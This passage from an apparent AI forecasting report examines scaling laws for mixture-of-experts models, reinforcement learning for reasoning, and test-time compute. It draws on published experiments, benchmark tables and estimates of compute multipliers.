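L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ·N^γ) + e

Here N is total parameters and S is sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive for each token. The first two terms and e are the same as in the dense law. The third term depends only on sparsity, and the fourth lets the effect of sparsity change with model size.

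At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, provided the team could also increase total parameters. The best sparse model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, and the compute saved per token went into training on more text. If total parameters are fixed, for example by a memory limit, the best sparsity is below the maximum. The best sparsity then falls as the training budget grows, and for models below about 500 million parameters it was usually zero, so a dense model was best.

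To test extrapolation, the team fitted the law without the runs at 98% sparsity, one step beyond the sparsities used for fitting, and then predicted those runs. The law explained 99% of the variation in the data used for fitting but only 68% in the held-out runs, where the mean squared error was ten times larger.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, refitted the same form to their own runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. They measured sparsity as the share of parameters that a token skips. For any one granularity, the form predicted the largest models, which they had held out, with errors below half a per cent. They added granularity to the fourth term because the coefficients changed so much from one granularity to the next. The new law predicted the held-out models to within about 0.008. It also predicts that finer experts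 always help, but in the runs the benefit levelled off once experts were between a quarter and an eighth as wide as a dense feed-forward network.

The two sets of coefficients give different loss floors and opposite effects of sparsity on the floor. With unlimited parameters and data, only e and the third term remain. In Abnar and colleagues' fit, λ is −0.17, and raising sparsity from 0 to 95% lowers the floor from 1.40 to 1.22. In Sarkar and colleagues' fit, λ is +0.12, and the same change raises the floor from 0.50 to 0.58. Differences in the definition of sparsity and in the training text can account for some of this disagreement, but Sarkar and colleagues also found that their data did not determine most of the coefficients separately, so the floor is uncertain here too.

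### Efficiency leverage

A more direct approach is to fit the compute multiplier itself rather than the loss. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for "efficiency leverage", its term for the compute multiplier with a dense model as the reference recipe.

The Ant Group team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. It first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data for each compute budget, separately for dense and MoE models. It then varied one design choice at a time, using up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP per run. To isolate sparsity, it kept the number and size of the active experts fixed and increased the total number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell with each increase. Loss was lowest at an intermediate granularity, and other choices, such as the share of compute that goes to attention, had little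 effect.

With the fitted constants, the resulting law simplifies to

leverage = (A + 0.0163)^−p, where p = 0.0761·log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117·log₂G − 0.0167·(log₂G)²

A is the share of experts active for each token, including shared ones, and C is training compute. G is granularity, defined as twice the model's width divided by an expert's width. The table gives the leverage at G = 12, which is close to the optimum.

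| Training compute (FLOP) | 12.5% of experts active | 3.1% active | 0.8% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10^20 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 10^22 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 10^24 | 4.8 | 12 | 20 |

Tian and colleagues tested the law by fitting it only to cases with a leverage below 6 and comparing it with the higher values they had held back, which it matched. They then used it to predict a leverage of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP with 3.1% of experts active. To test that prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens. One was Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The dense model used about 7.2 times as much compute, and the two models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other.

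The Ling-mini-beta run used roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 17 times more than the largest runs used to fit the law, so this was a fairly successful extrapolation. However, it rests on a single pair of models. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a gap of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about a quarter more compute at the dense model's scale, so the true leverage could be nearer 6 or 9 than 7.

### Why the advantage grows with compute

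In the scaling law of Tian and colleagues, leverage rises by about 26% with every tenfold increase in compute when 3.1% of experts are active, so it is proportional to C^0.10. If loss is a simple power of compute, as they assume, the MoE curve's exponent is about 10% larger than the dense curve's, the same proportional change as a rise from 0.10 to 0.11. The two curves cross far below any practical scale, so the MoE recipe is ahead in every experiment.

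A lower loss floor could produce the same pattern. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity reduced loss by about the same amount at every compute budget they tried, as a lower floor would. The two explanations are hard to tell apart over the two orders of magnitude in these experiments, but their predictions diverge at frontier scale. A change in the coefficient alone also has some theoretical support, since *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents alone.

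Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of MoE models shrinks as models grow. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the study's use of the same amount of training data for every model. They estimate that the best MoE model trains on 1.5 times as many tokens as the best dense model at 10^20 FLOP, and 1.8 times as many at 10^22 FLOP, so the larger MoE models in Clark's study were probably undertrained. The explanation is convincing, and it supports Forethought's suspicion that Gundlach and colleagues were wrong to treat the gain from MoE as independent of scale.

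### Equal loss, unequal scores

A compute multiplier measured on loss need not hold for every capability. Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart had almost the same loss, and the MoE model's average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0. The individual scores differed much more:

| Benchmark | Dense model | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Plus (coding) | 35.4 | 51.8 |
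| OpenBookQA (science knowledge) | 68.6 | 75.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |

A forecaster would conclude from BBH that the MoE model was worth much less than seven times its compute, but would conclude the opposite from HumanEval-Plus.

Abnar and colleagues also compared models at equal loss. They found that sparsity made no difference on most tasks, but denser models did better at reading comprehension. They suggest that such tasks depend on how much computation the model does per token, whereas knowledge tasks depend on how much it can store. The Ling results fit this idea only partly, since the MoE model did much worse on BBH but better on RACE, a reading comprehension test. If this explanation is right, writing out reasoning should help MoE models more than dense ones, because it adds computation.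 On GSM8K, an MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family gained more accuracy per extra word of reasoning than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, although it was the only MoE model in the comparison.

### Costs outside the FLOP count

The compute estimate 6ND doesn't account for the memory and communication that an MoE model needs. The model has to store all its experts, including those that a given token skips. At 16-bit precision, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 1,250 GB, while the 37 billion parameters used for each token would need about 70 GB. The experts must be spread over many chips, and tokens must be sent between chips. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek uses groups of 144 GPUs to generate text with V3 and R1.

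Sarkar and colleagues estimated which designs are best when the budget is chip time instead of FLOP. When only FLOP are counted, their law always predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest design within the range of the data. But on a cluster of 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the densest, and very fine experts took 2.66 times as long as the coarsest. With these slowdowns included, the best designs left about 91.5 to 96.3% of parameters unused per token, a range that includes DeepSeek-V3. For a small cluster running for five days, the best design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one.

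The team then trained four models with up to 250 billion total parameters, and its performance model correctly ranked them by hardware efficiency. For much of training, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters reached a given loss with fewer FLOP than one with 8.5 billion, but the larger model used the chips more efficiently and did better when the team measured chip time instead. The gap was small by the end, so this is only modest evidence for the exact optimum. Still, a curve plotted against FLOP will show a larger gain for sparse models than one plotted against GPU-hours or dollars.

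In more than 670 models, Wan and colleagues found that loss was lowest with 18 to 25 times as many total as active parameters, though the optimum was very flat. They always used 8 of 288 experts, so they could raise this ratio only by moving compute out of attention and dense layers and into the experts, and at some point attention had too little. Their result is about how much of a model should consist of experts. It leaves open how many experts to have, so it does not show that sparsity has a limit when hardware costs are ignored.

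### Applying the fits to frontier models

No developer appears to have published a direct comparison of mixture-of-experts and dense models at frontier scale. DeepSeek-V3 used over 3,000 times as much compute as the largest runs of Abnar and colleagues and about 11,000 times as much as the largest runs behind the leverage law. Measuring DeepSeek-V3's multiplier would require training dense models on the same data with perhaps ten times as much compute.

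Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, allows a rough check of the leverage law. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 3.5% of its experts active and a granularity of 7, the law gives a multiplier of about 12, so it should match a dense model trained with 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that its base model was the strongest open one then available, which would make it at least as good as Llama. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the models also differed in data and many other parts of the recipe. If the multiplier had stopped growing at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, it would be only 4.8, and better data could easily have made up the difference.

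There is even less evidence for the sparser models that developers were training by 2026. Only Abnar and colleagues clearly tested extrapolation to higher sparsity, and their law predicted the held-out runs at 98% sparsity poorly. Ling-mini-beta, the model used to test the leverage law, had a sparsity well within the range of the law's data. Sarkar and colleagues had data from models with up to 98.5% of parameters unused, and their staged runs went up to 96.6%, but they compared MoE models only with one another. The general form of these laws has carried over to new models, but researchers have had to refit the coefficients.

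Scarce data could also reduce the advantage. All the fits assume fresh text, and MoE models need more of it than dense models for the same compute. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models also overfit more when text repeats, in experiments with models of 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. If web text grows as slowly as Kim and colleagues expect, a multiplier measured on fresh text will be too high for developers who have to repeat text.

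A 12-fold multiplier equals about 20 months of growth in training compute at 4.5-fold a year. A forecast from a curve fitted to dense models would have been wrong by that much when developers switched to mixture-of-experts models. Under the leverage law, a second jump of that size is unlikely, because at DeepSeek-V3's scale, halving the share of active experts again would raise the multiplier by only about 40%, and each further halving would add less.

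## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The loss law describes how well a model predicts text. It has no term for reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning, which comes after pretraining and trains the model to reach correct answers. A small amount of RL can raise a model's performance far above a curve fitted to models trained without it, and performance then follows a different curve as RL continues.

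### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which a model with 8 billion parameters works on 48 maths problems at each step.

1. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, 768 in all. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. Each can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution.
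2. A program compares the final answer with the known one. A correct answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, whatever the reasoning was like.
3. The training software subtracts the problem's average reward from the reward for each answer. Researchers call the result the advantage.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A cap on the size of the change stops one batch from moving the model too far.

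Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is −0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to almost 1.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

RL therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 report on the company's first reasoning model, describes a filter that selects them. The model tries each problem 16 times, and the system keeps the problem only if 5% to 80% of the attempts succeed. The model then generates 128 answers to each remaining problem and trains on them only if 10% to 80% are correct. As the model improves, more problems become too easy, so the developer has to find harder ones with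 answers that a program or another model can check.

RL uses most of its hardware to generate answers. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs for this and 16 for training. But training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the total arithmetic. It needs so many GPUs because a model has to finish one token before it can start the next, which leaves much of each chip idle. The team measures RL compute in GPU-hours, and a GPU-hour of RL involves less arithmetic than a GPU-hour of pretraining, so forecasters who add the two stages together should account for the difference.

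### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, 25 days later. The two share their architecture and pretraining, so comparing them comes close to a controlled test of what RL adds. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 on the ECI (90% interval 128.6 to 135.6) and R1 at 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8). The 6.6-point gap equals a little over a year of progress at the pace of frontier models without reasoning training.

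DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by RL alone, needed little extra compute. Its RL run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. This is a ratio of GPU-hours, and the share of FLOP was probably lower.

Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 models gives a rough estimate of how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same gap. Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameter counts. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10.1 points on the ECI, and going from 70 to 405 billion added 3.5. At either rate, 3.75% more pretraining compute would have added less than 0.2 points. A gain of 6.6 points would have required about 4 times as much compute at the steeper rate and 28 times as much at the shallower one, so even the lower estimate implies that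 the relationship between compute and capability changed.

V3 and R1 differ in more than RL. DeepSeek had already given V3 ordinary instruction tuning, including some reasoning examples distilled from an early R1-type model. It trained R1 by fine-tuning on written-out solutions, then RL, then more fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, then RL that also covered helpfulness and safety. The 3.75% figure covers only R1-Zero's run, while the ECI score is for R1. R1 also writes much longer answers, using 71 million tokens on one set of tests according to Artificial Analysis (2025), so part of its lead comes from inference compute.

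An updated V3 from March 2025 helps separate these effects. DeepSeek kept the base model and improved the post-training, but did not make V3 a reasoning model. The update scored 137.1, closing 60% of the gap to R1. Its interval, 134.0 to 138.7, is wide enough that the true share could be much smaller or close to the whole. Still, a good part of R1's lead may have come from better post-training that developers can also apply to models that answer directly.

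The size of the jump also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* lists V3 at 19% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, and its *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* lists the original R1 at 31%. But METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, found R1 only marginally better than V3 and roughly level with frontier models from September 2024 (*DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, 2025). DeepSeek's RL concentrated on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming puzzles, and many benchmarks consist of similar problems. A forecaster who used the ECI gap to predict progress on long autonomous tasks would have expected too much from R1.

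### A curve for RL compute

A single pair of models can't tell a forecaster what ten times as much RL would do. Khatri and colleagues ran more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments to find out how performance grows during RL. They held back 1,000 maths problems from the training set, had the model try each one 16 times after every 100 steps, and fitted the share of correct answers to

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

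C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the share of correct answers at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

The team combined the best settings from its experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL. To test the curve, it trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve only to data from the first 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645 and an exponent of 1.70, and the second half of the run closely followed the prediction. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also extrapolated well to 45,000. Scout had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller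 model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute. The ceiling therefore depends on the pretrained model as well as the RL recipe.

Well above C_mid, the formula becomes a power law in which the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^−B. With B = 1.70, doubling the compute removes 69% of that distance. In pretraining, where the Chinchilla data give an exponent of 0.178, doubling the compute removes only 12% of the reducible loss. The two measures are different, but the contrast explains why RL can produce large gains quickly and then stall. With B = 1.70, a 13-fold increase in RL compute takes a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used over ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, so one model generation can cover nearly the whole useful range of a fixed recipe.

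Twofold and nearly threefold extrapolations are short compared with those for pretraining, where Tian and colleagues predicted a run 17 times larger than those they had fitted. Predicting the next tenfold increase requires going well beyond what these tests support.

### Ceilings and speed

Some parts of an RL recipe change the performance ceiling, and others mainly change how fast the model approaches it. In the team's experiments, three ways of scaling the advantages performed about equally well. Generating answers continuously, instead of alternating between generation and training, mainly sped up progress. Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

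Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect on the fitted ceiling. The GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that train the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training formula uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding errors distort the updates. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

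Forecasters need to know whether a recipe change raises the ceiling or lowers C_mid, as a worked example shows. The table compares three recipes with R₀ = 0.20 and B = 1. Two have a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours, with ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61. The third keeps the lower ceiling but halves C_mid to 2,000. The last column gives the compute multiplier for raising the ceiling.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling 0.52 | Ceiling 0.52, twice as fast | Ceiling 0.61 | Multiplier for the higher ceiling |
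|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.264 | 0.307 | 0.282 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.360 | 0.413 | 0.405 | 1.8 |
| 12,000 | 0.440 | 0.474 | 0.508 | 8.2 |
| 16,000 | 0.456 | 0.484 | 0.528 | infinite |
| 100,000 | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.594 | infinite |

The faster recipe has a multiplier of 2 at every scale. The recipe with the higher ceiling has a smaller multiplier in a short run, but from about 14,200 GPU-hours the original recipe cannot match it with any amount of compute. A laboratory that compared the two improved recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the faster one. Their curves cross at about 5,100 GPU-hours, and by 100,000 the faster recipe is 8 percentage points behind.

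Khatri and colleagues ran most of their initial comparisons for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some recipes became unstable beyond that, and they excluded about the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits. The ceiling of 0.52 is therefore extrapolated from a short range of data well below the predicted plateau. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL suggest an error of about 0.02 in a fitted ceiling, but those runs were stable and lasted 16,000 GPU-hours, so the error for the short comparisons could be larger.

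Whether a change affects the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. When the team removed one component of ScaleRL at a time and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Scout. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 is the fix's effect on a fragile early recipe, so it can't be added to the gains from other improvements.

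### Straight lines and plateaus

Other researchers describe RL scores with a log-linear law, R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref), under which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The slope b is the gain per unit of log compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line equals the starting score R₀. Meta reported this pattern in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. The law has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts scores above 100%. Over the middle of an S-shaped curve, however, the log-linear and S-shaped laws look almost the same.

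In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point total compute had nearly doubled.

Their early data for the maths-and-code model on the 2024 AIME do little to distinguish a log-linear law from an S-shaped one. Both laws explain about 98% or more of the variation up to step 200, where the log-linear law puts the score at 47% and the S-shaped law at 45%. At step 350 the predictions are 55% and 46%, respectively. By step 2,000 they would be 79% and 46%, and the log-linear law would pass 100% before step 10,000.

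In the extra 150 steps, the maths-and-code model levelled off on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicted, while the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line. Both laws reliably predicted maths benchmark scores and average scores up to about twice the fitted compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable because those scores fluctuated more during training.

The fitted ceilings were even less certain than the predictions. For the maths-and-code model on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the ceiling was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it used training steps. The model had already scored 36.7% by step 200, so the first fit implies about 12 percentage points of further improvement and the second about one. For the maths-only model, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 100%, the highest value the team allowed, and the curve's midpoint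 was far beyond the data.

Khatri and colleagues had similar trouble with a different curve, a power law with a ceiling. When they fitted it to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The run levelled off near 0.65, which the S-shaped curve predicted from either starting point.

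Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for why both laws work. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and RL gradually makes valid strategies more likely. Both laws approximate this increase in probability, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the range of probabilities covered. This justifies using either law over a short stretch of training, but not over a long one.

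### Transfer to other tasks

In their scaling experiments, Khatri and colleagues mostly tested models on new problems of the kind used in training. A capability index covers many other tasks, and RL can raise or lower performance on those. Cheng and colleagues trained a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems and for the same number of steps as Qwen. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training.

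| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Both models improved at maths, but on each of the other four tests one improved and the other got worse. Their earlier training probably explains some of the contrast, since Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen was a raw base model. Output format also affects scores. On one ToolUse question, Qwen made the correct call both before and after RL, but after RL it also generated a fake tool reply and made more calls, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

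The training mix can matter as much as the amount of training. With the extra 5,000 coding problems, Qwen reached 46.2% on AIME 2024, 13 points above the version trained on maths alone. Microsoft AI found transfer in the opposite direction. Training on maths and science problems improved its model's performance on software engineering and tool use, while training on those tasks neither helped nor harmed its maths and science scores. A forecaster therefore can't apply the RL gain measured on one base model to another, even when the problems and algorithm are the same.

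### A long climb with a changing recipe

MAI-Thinking-1 shows what RL can achieve at a much larger scale. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters and about a trillion in total. Microsoft AI trained the base model on 33.55 trillion tokens (about 7 × 10^24 FLOP). The training data included no text generated by other models and no examples of written-out reasoning. The model then learned to reason through RL, and the finished version scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

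Microsoft AI did not distill from other companies' models, so these results are good evidence that RL can build strong reasoning without an outside teacher model. The largest RL job ran on 4,864 chips, 4,096 of which generated answers. Running all 4,864 chips for one day uses about 117,000 chip-hours, more than Khatri and colleagues used in their longest run.

Microsoft AI reports log-linear improvement over many thousands of steps. This seems to contradict the plateau that Khatri and colleagues found, but the Microsoft team kept changing the recipe during the climb:

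- It raised the maximum length of an answer from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in a series of doublings.
- It moved the climb to newer base models as they became available.
- When a run collapsed, it fine-tuned a pretrained model on about a million successful answers from the earlier RL and resumed from there.
- It lowered the learning rate for longer answers and removed a penalty on length at the final stage.

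Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer answers and using a stronger base model both raise the ceiling. The log-linear trend could therefore consist of several S-shaped curves, with the team raising the ceiling before each one flattened. If this is right, the S-shaped law describes what more compute does for a fixed recipe, and the log-linear trend describes what a capable team achieves by continually improving the recipe. A forecast based on the log-linear trend then assumes that the team will keep finding such improvements, even though answer length can't keep doubling without large increases in compute.

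Microsoft AI also trained separate specialist models for maths and science, for software and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their answers and finished with a short round of RL. An analyst who counted only that last round would greatly underestimate the RL compute behind the final model.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more likely to use reasoning it already had. The usual test is Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model when both get many attempts.

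Cheng and colleagues recount a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues in which RL models outperformed their base models when given few attempts, but the base models solved a wider range of problems when given many. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year in ProRL. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

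Cheng and colleagues found that RL on maths could lower or raise the same Qwen model's score with many attempts, depending on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, it raised the score with one attempt from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered the score with 1,024 attempts from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, the score with 1,024 attempts rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles that the base model rarely solved, it rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% for the version also trained on code.

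The AIME results are weak evidence for either side. Each year's set has only 30 questions, and two questions in each set account for the whole difference. On three of those four questions, the better model was right only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about one correct answer in that many attempts. The fourth question is stronger evidence, because the RL model solved it 24 times and the base model never did. Guessing is an even bigger problem on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and the base model scored 100% with 1,024 attempts.

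The team also used a language model to classify the strategies in each model's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, which suggests that RL concentrates a model on fewer approaches. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because one that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical model, changing only the probabilities of existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

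If RL mainly strengthens existing abilities, forecasters could use the base model's success over many attempts to estimate roughly what RL could achieve, and progress in pretraining would still set the limit. As a rough check, the table uses the Qwen results to compare the base model's scores over several attempts with the RL models' scores on a single attempt, all in per cent.

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 4 attempts | Base, 16 attempts | Maths RL, 1 attempt | Maths-and-code RL, 1 attempt |
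|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 86.2 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 32.3 | 51.4 | 33.5 | 44.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 33.2 | 24.0 | 31.2 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 |

After RL on maths, the model scored about as well with one attempt as the base model did with four, except on CodeContests, where it did worse. Adding code to the RL training raised scores further, but never to the base model's score with 16 attempts. Sampling the base model 16 times per problem could therefore have given a reasonable upper bound on the result of this short RL run. The base model's score on a single attempt would have been a poor guide, as would its average loss on text, which carries little information about solutions that appear once in 16 attempts.

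If RL can add new abilities, sampling the base model doesn't put an upper bound on what the model can do after RL. Forecasters then have to treat RL compute as a separate input, with a ceiling that depends on the recipe, the training problems and the base model. A base model's failures would also be weak evidence about what its developer could build from it.

The evidence so far fits the convenient view best for short runs on familiar kinds of problems. It fits less well for long runs and for tasks on which the base model almost always fails. In those cases, the two views are hard to tell apart. A base model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still succeed up to about 0.3% of the time, which is enough for RL to build on if the developer generates enough answers.

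## Compute spent while answering

Cheng and colleagues' results with 16 attempts suggest that compute used while a model answers can replace some of the compute used to train it. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. That is tiny compared with its pretraining compute, but the developer has to use it again for every question.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

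Developers can control how long a model reasons before it answers. *Budget forcing*, a method from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), does this with the marker that ends the model's reasoning. To extend the reasoning, it blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", which encourages the model to check its work. To shorten the reasoning, it inserts the marker early, so the model has to give its best answer so far.

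Another option is to generate several answers and pick one. Final accuracy is the chance that at least one answer is correct, multiplied by the chance of picking a correct one when there is one. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 66% chance of being right at least once in three independent attempts. If it picks a correct answer in 70% of those cases, its final accuracy is 46%.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that how a model chooses among its attempts can matter more than the extra attempts themselves. Five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems. When the models judged their own candidates, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct, fewer than the 419 they got right with a single attempt. Many of the losses occurred when the judging step returned no usable choice. Submitting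 the first available program in those cases would have raised the total to 437. Picking the program that passed the most public examples for the problem would have raised it to 453, at a lower cost. The totals for all three selection methods come from the same set of generated programs.

A model can also criticize and revise its own answer, but revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it ruins. Suppose it fixes 20% of wrong answers and ruins 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses 2.5, so the same procedure can start to lower accuracy as models improve.

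*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares ways of using more tokens to answer competitive programming problems. A single answer of about 60,000 tokens was correct about 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, repeatedly checking and refining one answer reached about 49%, while independent attempts reached about 45%. Refinement alone levelled off near 55%. Combining 16 parallel threads with 16 rounds of refinement reached 61%, but took 7.6 million tokens, about 127 times as many as a single answer.

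Several agents can also work on one task at the same time. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis of such swarms by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who found that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

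Most of these curves end before the model fills its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once (a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). Beyond that limit, a model has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work. Ord guesses that the gains from longer reasoning would slow somewhat there, which could make swarms more competitive.

### One model, eight scores

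Developers usually offer these choices as an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of general reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at several settings on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The table gives the results and the cost of the whole test, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Effort | Score, Standard harness | Cost | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
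|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

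Astra's training compute is the same in all eight cases, so a fit that predicts scores from training compute alone gives a single prediction and can't account for a range from 38.6% to 99.9%.

With the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort setting from medium to max added 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. Higher effort would normally cost more, but Astra finished the games in fewer moves and so made fewer calls to the model. The effort setting is therefore a poor measure of the amount spent.

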